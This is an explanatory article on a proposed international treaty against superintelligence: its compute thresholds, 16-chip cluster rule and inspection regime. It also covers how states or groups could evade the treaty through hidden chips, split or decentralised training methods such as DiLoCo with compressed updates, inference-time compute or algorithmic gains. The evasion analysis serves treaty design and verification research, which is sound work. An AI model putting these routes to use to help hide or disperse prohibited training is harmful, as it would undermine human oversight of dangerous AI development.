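# How Hidden or Dispersed AI Training Could Undermine a Treaty Against Superintelligence

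## What would a treaty against superintelligence forbid, and how would it be checked?

Under a proposed treaty against superintelligence, states would promise not to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would let one another check that they keep the promise. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaigners have published drafts since 2023. These drafts are all based on the fact that the most capable AI systems have needed enormous amounts of computing on specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. A state or company might evade such a treaty by doing the computing at a secret site, splitting it among many small sites or several countries, or finding methods that need far less of it. How serious each possibility is depends on what exactly a treaty would forbid and what its inspectors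 would examine.

At the end of 2026 many of the people who build the most advanced AI want to go slower, but no major government has agreed to stop. In July, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On September 12 the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A slower pace is much less than a ban, though, and Amodei ranked a general "pause" as the hardest international agreement to achieve (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).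 By November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a view that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Calls for an outright ban come mostly from outside the laboratories, as in Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The Trump administration prefers light regulation, and the Treasury's reply to talk of a pause was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This American claim about Chinese policy is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was yet worried enough to agree to a halt.

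### Training, inference and the counting of computation

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. The developer's chips run data through the network, compare the output with the desired one, and adjust the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, repeating this many times. The first and usually largest stage, pre-training, uses general data such as text from the internet. Post-training then refines the model, for example to follow instructions or work through long problems. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers or do other work, and it doesn't change the parameters.

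The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. Treaty drafters use it as a yardstick, so a cluster of "16 H100-equivalents" is as fast as sixteen H100s, whatever chips it contains. A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Developers therefore train one model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Inference, which means running a trained model, needs much less traffic between chips, and inspectors can use that difference to help tell it from training.

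### What the MIRI draft forbids

The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They published it in November 2025 with article-by-article commentary. They argue for a halt because they believe that nobody knows how to give an AI reliable goals, that today's methods produce systems whose inner workings even their makers do not understand, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone. They want the halt to last until researchers know how to give an AI reliable goals, possibly for decades.

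Article I of the draft forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody can tell in advance which step would be fatal. That wording would lead to constant disputes about intentions. The draft avoids some of them by presuming that unauthorised AI development that exceeds the numerical limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

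The draft bans any training run above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. For runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold, a developer must first hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total computation. Training may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, have approved it in writing. The code may use only techniques from an approved list, and the inspectorate can request copies of the model during training or order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the treaty. The inspectorate may grant exceptions, even above the Strict Threshold, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

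The danger comes from a system's capabilities, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit those directly, but no one can confidently predict them before training. Their draft instead counts computing operations, a proxy that can be measured beforehand. Developers could try to evade the limit by training in shorter number formats, which chips process faster, so the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

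The Strict Threshold is slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and many others were already well past the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions an estimate that some 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold because they expect models below it to be safe given the methods of the time. They also wanted a margin for better methods, since they rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. They cite precedents for setting a limit below current practice, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

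The Monitored Threshold is set at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much computing had so far proved harmless, a hobbyist would not cross it by accident, and overseeing training in the range above it would show inspectors how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computing. The post-training limit addresses a different problem. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the owners of many had released the weights for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can try to stop people from making large modifications to them.

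All of these values are provisional, and the 2025 ones are already slightly out of date. The draft lets a technical body revise the thresholds. In an emergency, its Director-General can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

### Sixteen chips

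The draft also limits hardware, because a limit on training is of little use if nobody can see the training happen. Parties must declare every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, and keep it in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between the machines total more than 25 gigabits a second (faster than internet connections outside data centres), or if their owner has networked them to perform work together. Under the last test, small sites that jointly train a model count as one cluster, however slow the link between them.

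The hardware limit restricts how quickly a training run can reach the training limits. Sixteen H100s, at 990 trillion operations a second each, perform 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP a second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would take about 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. At half the theoretical speed, these times would double.

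| Limit in the draft | FLOP | What the draft does above it | 16 H100s at full 16-bit speed | 16 H100s at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Requires approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| Post-training limit | 10^23 | Bans post-training of older models | 73 days | 146 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Bans all training | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues also arrive at 7.3 days and two years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out. Their figures are therefore practical estimates for a developer who can train in 8-bit arithmetic, and minimum times for one who cannot.

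The draft relies on the last row. Someone with the largest cluster that needs no declaration would have to run it for two years or more to reach the prohibited scale, and by then the model would not be worth the effort. But the limits in the other rows are easier to pass. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an undeclared cluster can pass 10^22 FLOP in a week or two, so no physical barrier stops someone from training in the lower part of the monitored band without seeking approval. The ban on large post-training runs has a similar weakness, since sixteen chips could pass 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks to five months.

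The table also assumes one cluster working alone. Twenty such clusters would pass 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks if they could train a single model together without losing any speed. The draft forbids owners to network small stockpiles into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

The limit is not set below 16 chips partly because a lower one would start to affect ordinary people, and partly because small clusters are so hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect serious difficulty. They call the 16-chip limit "likely to be challenging" to enforce, though they say it might have to drop to eight.

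### Finding the chips and watching them

Parties would have 120 days after the treaty entered into force to locate their covered clusters, list them in a register with serial numbers where possible, and bring them into declared facilities. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the inspectorate had certified their destruction. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

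New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory they use. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. Scher and colleagues say China's emerging domestic supply chain complicates this, but they still think monitoring existing production is quite feasible.

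They reject tracking only new chips, even though it would be simpler and new production will soon far exceed the existing stock. In their view, the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that escape monitoring, and a small share of a very large total could be enough for a prohibited project.

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing, so the draft also allows on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It also allows for operators to declare what their chips have been computing, which inspectors can check by rerunning some of the work. Inspectors could also restrict the hardware. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with deliberately slow cables can keep serving an existing model but cannot efficiently train a new one. Controls built into the chips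 might one day do much of this remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state. Until then, they see no substitute for physical access. If inspectors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

The emphasis on training rests on a judgement that is now out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their everyday use to speed the creation of superintelligence, so inference was a much smaller concern than training. They added that once an AI could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would need more invasive controls on inference as well. In November 2026, Anthropic promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would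 wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future ones more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks the promise as hopelessly small. The promise matters to treaty drafters because two weeks without such research would count as a concession only if that research were already an ordinary use of new models.

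Hardware controls also don't stop people from developing better AI methods, so the draft treaty restricts research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, including research on training at scattered sites. The treaty would enforce all its restrictions through short-notice inspections and, as a last resort, force.

### Two other designs

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), gives much less detail on checking. States would prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. The upper threshold is nominally the one MIRI later chose, though Miotti counted 32-bit operations. His prohibition covers possession and use as well as development, so it would also apply to the models that the MIRI draft leaves in service. States would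 report their own large concentrations of advanced chips. Miotti recognises that there must be some way to verify those reports and detect secret facilities, but he leaves the protocol for outside investigators, and the agency that would employ them, to later negotiation. The proposal has no counterpart to the 16-chip rule. To account for better methods, states would hold a conference at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, which Miotti expects will have to come down.

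The other design has a different aim from MIRI's. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting AI development, published *AI 2040*, a scenario running to 2040 that it offers as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a scheme called Plan A, which rests on what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains the mechanism. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side may audit. These steps resemble the MIRI draft, but under Plan A companies go on training more capable models in those data centres, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate.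 In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, and spend roughly a decade using it to work out how to make anything stronger safe.

Astral Codex Ten's main argument for letting development continue, despite fears of superintelligence, is that treaties break down over time. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, faltered in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt that collapses after a decade returns everyone to the race, so on this view the parties should use the time to make progress. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that a short pause might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard the underlying problem is, and that early human-level systems may be impossible to trust with solving it. The AI Futures Project includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, in its scenario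 and concedes that it "might even be better than Plan A". Lifland, writing on the group's blog, uses the name Plan S for the MIRI draft and would accept either plan.

Hidden computing power also threatens the two designs differently. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a rival who put the missing 1.5 per cent into a secret military project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Declared projects keep advancing under this plan, and according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of it, a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. The MIRI draft halts other projects, so a secret one would have no competitor to outrun and could take as long as it stayed hidden.

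## Which activities would bring a party closer to superintelligence?

Even with unlimited time, a secret project would have to get more capability out of its chips, people and ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names computing power, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress, and argues that a lasting halt has to address all three because gains in one can offset limits on another. A simple calculation shows how the three combine, and most ways of breaking a treaty amount to raising one number in that calculation.

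### Five quantities that multiply

The size of a training run is the product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually achieves.

This product counts operations, but some developers get more out of an operation than others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe algorithmic efficiency in terms of the computing budget a model needs to reach a given level of performance: the smaller the budget, the more efficient the method. Multiplying by this efficiency gives effective compute:

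effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a base year. If that year's methods count as 1, methods that reach the same result with half the operations count as 2. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the training compute of the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold, and they estimated that methods became 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute. They thought 25 was probably too low, though they were unsure how well it represented AI as a whole.

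| Quantity | What raises it | Main limit in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Hiding, smuggling or renting chips; linking separate sites | Declaration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Speed per chip | Better chip designs and manufacturing | Restrictions on chip research |
| Utilisation | Faster connections and better software | No separate limit |
| Duration | Running the chips for longer | Ceiling on total FLOP |
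| Algorithmic efficiency | Better methods and data | Restrictions on AI research; list of approved techniques |

Because the quantities multiply, modest gains in each can produce a large gain overall. Sixteen H100s working at half their full speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a quarter of the Strict Threshold. Suppose their owner links them to a second site with sixteen more, without losing any speed, and the owner's researchers find a way to get the same result from half the operations. Each step doubles effective compute, so together they quadruple it to 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model would be about as capable as one trained at the Strict Threshold with the old methods, but an inspector who counted operations would find only 5 × 10^23, half the prohibited amount. The owner would still have broken the rule on declaring clusters and trained without approval, but would not have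 crossed the limit meant to cap capability.

A software improvement makes every existing chip more useful, whereas a hardware improvement helps only with chips bought afterwards, as the research group Epoch AI (2025) notes in *GATE*, its model of how AI automation might affect the economy. This difference matters to a treaty because a state that designs a faster chip still has to manufacture it somewhere, but it can apply a better training method the same week to every chip it has hidden.

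### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats algorithmic efficiency as a single number that applies to training runs of any size. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its model, along with the omission of data quality and availability. Some of the most important innovations give much larger gains in big runs than in small ones, and Scher reports that many ideas that look good in small experiments work less well at scale. A project with few chips may therefore gain less from a published method than the formula suggests, and may not be able to tell which of its own ideas are good. The formula also omits engineering skill. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that large training runs are difficult to engineer, so chips alone do not guarantee a powerful model.

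Other omissions help a violator. The formula can count the operations used in post-training, but post-training starts from a model that somebody else may have trained. Someone who downloads a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^23 FLOP of post-training benefits from all of that computing after doing only about one per cent of it. If the formula were applied only to the new run, it would understate the total computing about a hundredfold. This is a reason for the MIRI draft to set a lower cap on post-training older models than on training new ones.

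Computing spent at inference can also stand in for training. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. Epoch AI writes the exchange as

equivalent training compute = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

where the multiplier is how much more computing the model spends on each task than usual, and m is somewhere between 1 and 2. Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and give it a hundred times the usual computing per task. If m is 2, it performs like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and if m is 1, like one trained with 10^26. Since nobody trains anything, neither of the draft's FLOP ceilings applies. The substitution has drawbacks: the user pays for the extra computing on every task, and the exchange stops working after a few factors of ten at most. But that estimate of the ceiling dates from 2023, before developers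 began selling models trained to reason at length, so it may be too low. Scher and colleagues mention such models as an early sign that their draft leans too heavily on limiting training.

Chips used only for inference could also bring a party closer to superintelligence, because the models they run can do AI research that raises algorithmic efficiency. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty enters into force.

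Finally, the formula describes neural networks, and a different kind of AI might need far less computing. Scher and colleagues mention connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring), brain-inspired designs, fast genetic algorithms and "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand. None of these has come close to the results of neural networks, but the draft defines AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards these alternatives. Its FLOP limits would do little to restrict them. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, so a system written entirely by hand would not involve one. Only the general ban on superintelligence and the restrictions on research would apply to such a system.

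### Capability, concealment and application

A treaty that restricted everything connected with AI would be too burdensome, so its drafters have to sort activities by their effects. Capability work raises one of the five quantities or gets more out of a finished model. Concealment work makes a violation harder to detect, such as by disguising training as inference or splitting a run into pieces that each fall below a limit. Application work does neither. For example, a hospital that uses well-known methods to train a model to find tumours on scans does not help anyone build a stronger general AI or hide a secret data centre.

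Many activities that would increase a party's AI capabilities would also make its training easier to hide. Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model together, lets a developer use more chips than any one site holds while keeping each site small. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that it could spread capabilities to more actors and make training harder to detect and shut down. More efficient chips do more computing with the same electricity. Scher and colleagues observe that a data centre full of them would also be easier to conceal, because it would draw less power for the same performance.

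Developing better training methods would bring a party closer to superintelligence. If a new method halves the computing needed, a project can build a stronger model with its existing chips, or the same model with half the chips and a smaller site. Gathering more chips also makes a project stronger, but it makes the project easier to find.

### The four categories in Article VIII

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", ASI being artificial superintelligence. It lists four categories of Restricted Research, which fit the sorting fairly well:

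| Category | What it covers | Quantity it raises | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing needed | Algorithmic efficiency | Capability, and concealment if the developer uses fewer chips |
| (b) | Distributed or decentralised training methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities; training methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds | Number of usable chips | Capability and concealment |
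| (c) | Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components | Number of chips, speed per chip | Capability, and concealment if new factories escape monitoring |
| (d) | Design of faster or more efficient AI chips | Speed per chip | Capability and concealment |

The draft divides this research into Controlled, which may continue under monitoring, and Banned. It leaves it to a research division of the treaty's technical body to decide which projects belong in each category, and the division could redraw both boundaries as the field changes. The draft encourages application work, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

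The categories vary in precision. To apply (a) and (b), somebody has to predict whether a method will "significantly" raise capabilities or make development possible outside monitored facilities. Categories (c) and (d) don't depend on either effect. Read literally, (d) covers a chip that does nothing except run existing medical software on less power, and only the article's opening test might exempt it.

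The draft is unclear about whether the ban covers research on inference. Category (a) refers to methods for training, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not change a model's parameters. Yet according to the commentary on the same article, the ban would have to cover advances in the algorithms used at inference. If a better way of searching through a model's answers improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training, the draft should specify whether research on it is allowed.

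Work on training data is hard to restrict because developers of harmless systems also clean and select their data. In a post about cheating by member states, MIRI's governance team treats the selection and generation of training data as a form of algorithmic innovation, but Scher concedes that the improvements a treaty is meant to stop may be hard to define. As rough substitutes for a precise definition, Scher suggests that a treaty could limit the share of AI-generated text in the data, the models allowed to generate it, or the subjects it covers.

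An application can also depend on a restricted method. For example, distributed training could let several hospitals train one imaging model without pooling their patients' scans. Kryś, Sharma and Egan list such privacy-preserving training as a benefit of the technique. The imaging model would be harmless, but the same method might also work for training a general-purpose model across hidden sites. Whether category (b) covered the method would depend on how far it could scale, which the hospitals might not know.

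The exemption for applications is also ambiguous, because it names "scientific discovery" as an example. A system that predicts the properties of alloys is an application, but one that forms hypotheses and designs experiments in any science could do the same in AI research. Some opponents of superintelligence hope to avoid such problems by permitting only "tool AI", which would not combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, likes the idea of steering development this way but suspects that the world would have to give up more of AI's benefits than advocates of tool AI expect.

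Nobody has yet settled these boundaries. MIRI acknowledged in its post that it had no good operational definition of Restricted Research, and in June 2026 Scher set the question aside to concentrate on verification. The four categories are clear enough to show what the drafters fear, but a laboratory would have to ask the research division whether a planned experiment was legal.

### Who might do it

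The same activity is more or less dangerous depending on who undertakes it, because few actors can raise all five quantities.

Under a treaty, a company inside a member state, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, would have the skill to improve methods and many chips monitored by inspectors. It could legally keep selling access to its existing models. Scher thinks such companies generally obey the law, so product work that drifts into capability research is the more likely problem. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing the ban on these companies, at least where the government sincerely wants to, because governments already ban some chemical and biological research with reasonable success.

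Non-state groups vary more. Scher imagines rogue academics with few resources and perhaps an ideological motive, who would advance slowly or through an entirely new approach, if at all. One reader of MIRI's post suggested a richer group, a Latin American drug cartel that buys unwanted chips and hires researchers the treaty has put out of work. MIRI called the problem non-trivial, but replied that chips would still have a legal market because owners could keep using them for inference, and that member states would suppress smuggling and recruitment much as they do with weapons and terrorism. A cartel could buy chips and some expertise, but it would need a lot of both, and few people know how to train the most advanced models.

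States outside the treaty can work on AI openly and might try to build superintelligence themselves. In a separate post on such states, MIRI also worries that they could do harm less directly, by attracting researchers from member states, hosting work that members want to hide, or continuing to improve chips and algorithms until much smaller clusters became dangerous. Export controls would keep most new chips from them, and their old ones would wear out. MIRI thinks a state short of chips would need many years of research to compensate with better algorithms.

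A member state that cheats in secret has the most options. It can hide chips before the treaty starts, pay for research, keep staff quiet and protect a site from foreign intelligence, and inspectors may not know the project exists. Carlsmith finds secret algorithmic research the hardest part to rule out. The United States might be satisfied that China was building no new data centres and still not know whether a secret team was improving algorithms on unmonitored chips. Such a team might also be tempted to use declared chips. Scher describes a project that tests ideas on a small hidden cluster and then trains on a large monitored one, which is why inspectors would want to check the code of permitted runs for undeclared methods.

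## How can one model be trained at many separate sites?

Standard training methods require chips to send one another so much data that training one model across hidden clusters would be impractically slow over ordinary internet connections. Methods published since 2023 cut that traffic by factors of hundreds or thousands. By March 2026, participants at scattered sites had used these methods to train a model with about 72 billion parameters.

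### Why developers keep their chips together

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error. To speed this up, developers can use data parallelism, in which they make many copies of the model and give each a different share of the batch. Each copy computes its own gradient. The copies then exchange gradients, average them and all make the same change, so they start the next step identical.

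Exchanging gradients means moving a lot of data, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates that at two bytes per number, the gradient of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up about 1.34 terabytes. Every copy has to send and receive that much at each step, and a step may last only about ten seconds. Data centres have connections fast enough for this. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), links inside a machine carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between machines carry tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that standard training of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3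 would take 5,000 years at that speed.

Standard training also runs only as fast as the slowest participant, and one broken chip can stop everything. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A data centre's staff can switch to a spare machine and restart from the last saved version. Avraham and colleagues point out that this does not work when the machines belong to strangers and some of them leave every few minutes, because the run would make little progress between restarts.

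### Exchanging less often

The simplest remedy is local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD). Standard SGD repeatedly computes a gradient from a random batch of data and uses it to update the model's parameters. In local SGD, each site takes many such steps on its own data before the sites average their parameters and continue from the average. If they exchange parameters every 100 steps instead of after every step, they send about a hundredth as much data.

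DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is a refinement that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It repeats the following cycle:

1. All sites begin with the same parameters.
2. Each site takes a fixed number of "inner" steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result as if it were a gradient, to take a single "outer" step.
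5. Every site adopts the updated parameters, and the cycle starts again.

If M sites start from parameters θ and site m ends its inner steps at θ_m, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of the sites' parameters, which is local SGD. DiLoCo's outer step adds momentum. It carries over part of the movement from earlier outer steps, so the model moves further in directions where the sites' updates keep pointing the same way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging. Sites can take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin used this interval to train an 8-billion-parameter model on two machines, total traffic between the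 machines fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the sites still exchange the whole model at once, and their chips sit idle until the exchange finishes. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them in turn. With 24 fragments and a 24-step cycle, for example, the sites would exchange one fragment at each step. They also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, which has little effect on quality if the delay is short. According to Epoch AI, sites that also shorten each number they send to four bits need about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard data parallelism.

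Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep the same pace. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back an updated fragment. It skips failed sites, which catch up when they return. Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which broke down once a year on average. With eight sites, the new method kept the system doing useful work 88 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for standard training that could continue without the broken chips. The resulting models, with 5 billion parameters, did equally well on tests of language and vision. The method also worked with two kinds of Google chip that ran at different speeds, and it could use extra chips that were available only part of the time. That matters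 for a treaty because an evader's chips would probably be a mixture of whatever it had managed to keep or buy.

### Sending less each time

Sites can also compress the updates they exchange. Quantisation rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so developers often add error feedback, in which each site records what it did not send and adds it to the next update. Small changes that keep recurring then add up until they are sent.

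*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines all three with long periods of local training. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block, for a total of 896 bits. Sending every number at 32 bits would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Sending every number at 16 bits, which is common in AI, would take about 73 times as many.

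Consider what this does for a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, one uncompressed update is 140 gigabytes. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 megabytes a second, so one upload takes 11,200 seconds, or 3.1 hours. Compression shrinks the update to about 1.9 gigabytes and the upload to about two and a half minutes. For a run of 100,000 steps, a site would spend the following time uploading:

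| What the site sends | Number of uploads | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update at every step | 100,000 | 3.1 hours | 35 years |
| Full update every 30 steps | 3,333 | 3.1 hours | 14 months |
| Full update every 500 steps | 200 | 3.1 hours | 26 days |
| Compressed update every 30 steps | 3,333 | 2.6 minutes | 6 days |

Lidin and colleagues used the interval in the last row. Between them, the two savings cut the traffic about 2,200-fold.

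The table leaves out downloads, which grow with the number of sites. In the Covenant system, every site downloads the compressed updates of all the sites whose work counts in that round. With 20 sites, each would download about 36 gigabytes from the other 19, which takes 49 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Lidin and colleagues assumed faster links, with 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They report that sites computed for 20 minutes and then paused for 70 seconds on average, so their chips worked about 94.5 per cent of the time. That pause seems too short to transfer files of this size at those speeds, so either the real connections were faster or some of the transfer overlapped with other work. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet by the company Prime Intellect, paused for 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing, although its model was a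 seventh of the size.

### What separation costs

Copies of a model that train separately on different data diverge, and averaging them usually gives a worse model than training a single one on all the data. Epoch AI calculates from experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025) that going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 64 sites would need 2.25 times as much compute as a single site to train an equally good model, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Divergence reduces effective compute by lowering algorithmic efficiency, while waiting for data reduces it by lowering utilisation.

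The figure for 10,000 sites is a long extrapolation, and later results are more favourable to distributed training. Douillard and colleagues found that training across eight sites matched standard training for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and they say the comparison improves as models grow. Other researchers are trying to reduce the loss of quality from adding more sites. In "gossip" methods, each site exchanges updates with a few others instead of with all of them. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* keeps chips busier than DiLoCo does on slow connections, and its training progress is comparable or nearly as good in models of up to about a billion parameters. *SPICE* (November 2026) describes a method in which each site sends fewer numbers to more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows. These results don't establish what would happen with hundreds of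 sites that each held a full copy of a large model, and Covenant-72B never averaged together more than 20 copies at a time.

The site with the least memory also limits how large the model can be, because with DiLoCo every site has to hold the entire model, along with records the training procedure keeps about each parameter. The parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model alone take up about 145 gigabytes. Covenant-72B's participants therefore each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*.

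Developers can get around this by splitting the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds only a few of the neural network's layers, so a site can be as small as a single consumer graphics card. Each site processes the data, passes its intermediate results to the site with the next layers, and later receives corrections from that site. The sites have to send intermediate results for every small batch of data, so this approach needs compression too. Cruz's team at Macrocosmos cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Epoch AI notes that the method suits large models better than small ones, because doubling a model's width quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic.

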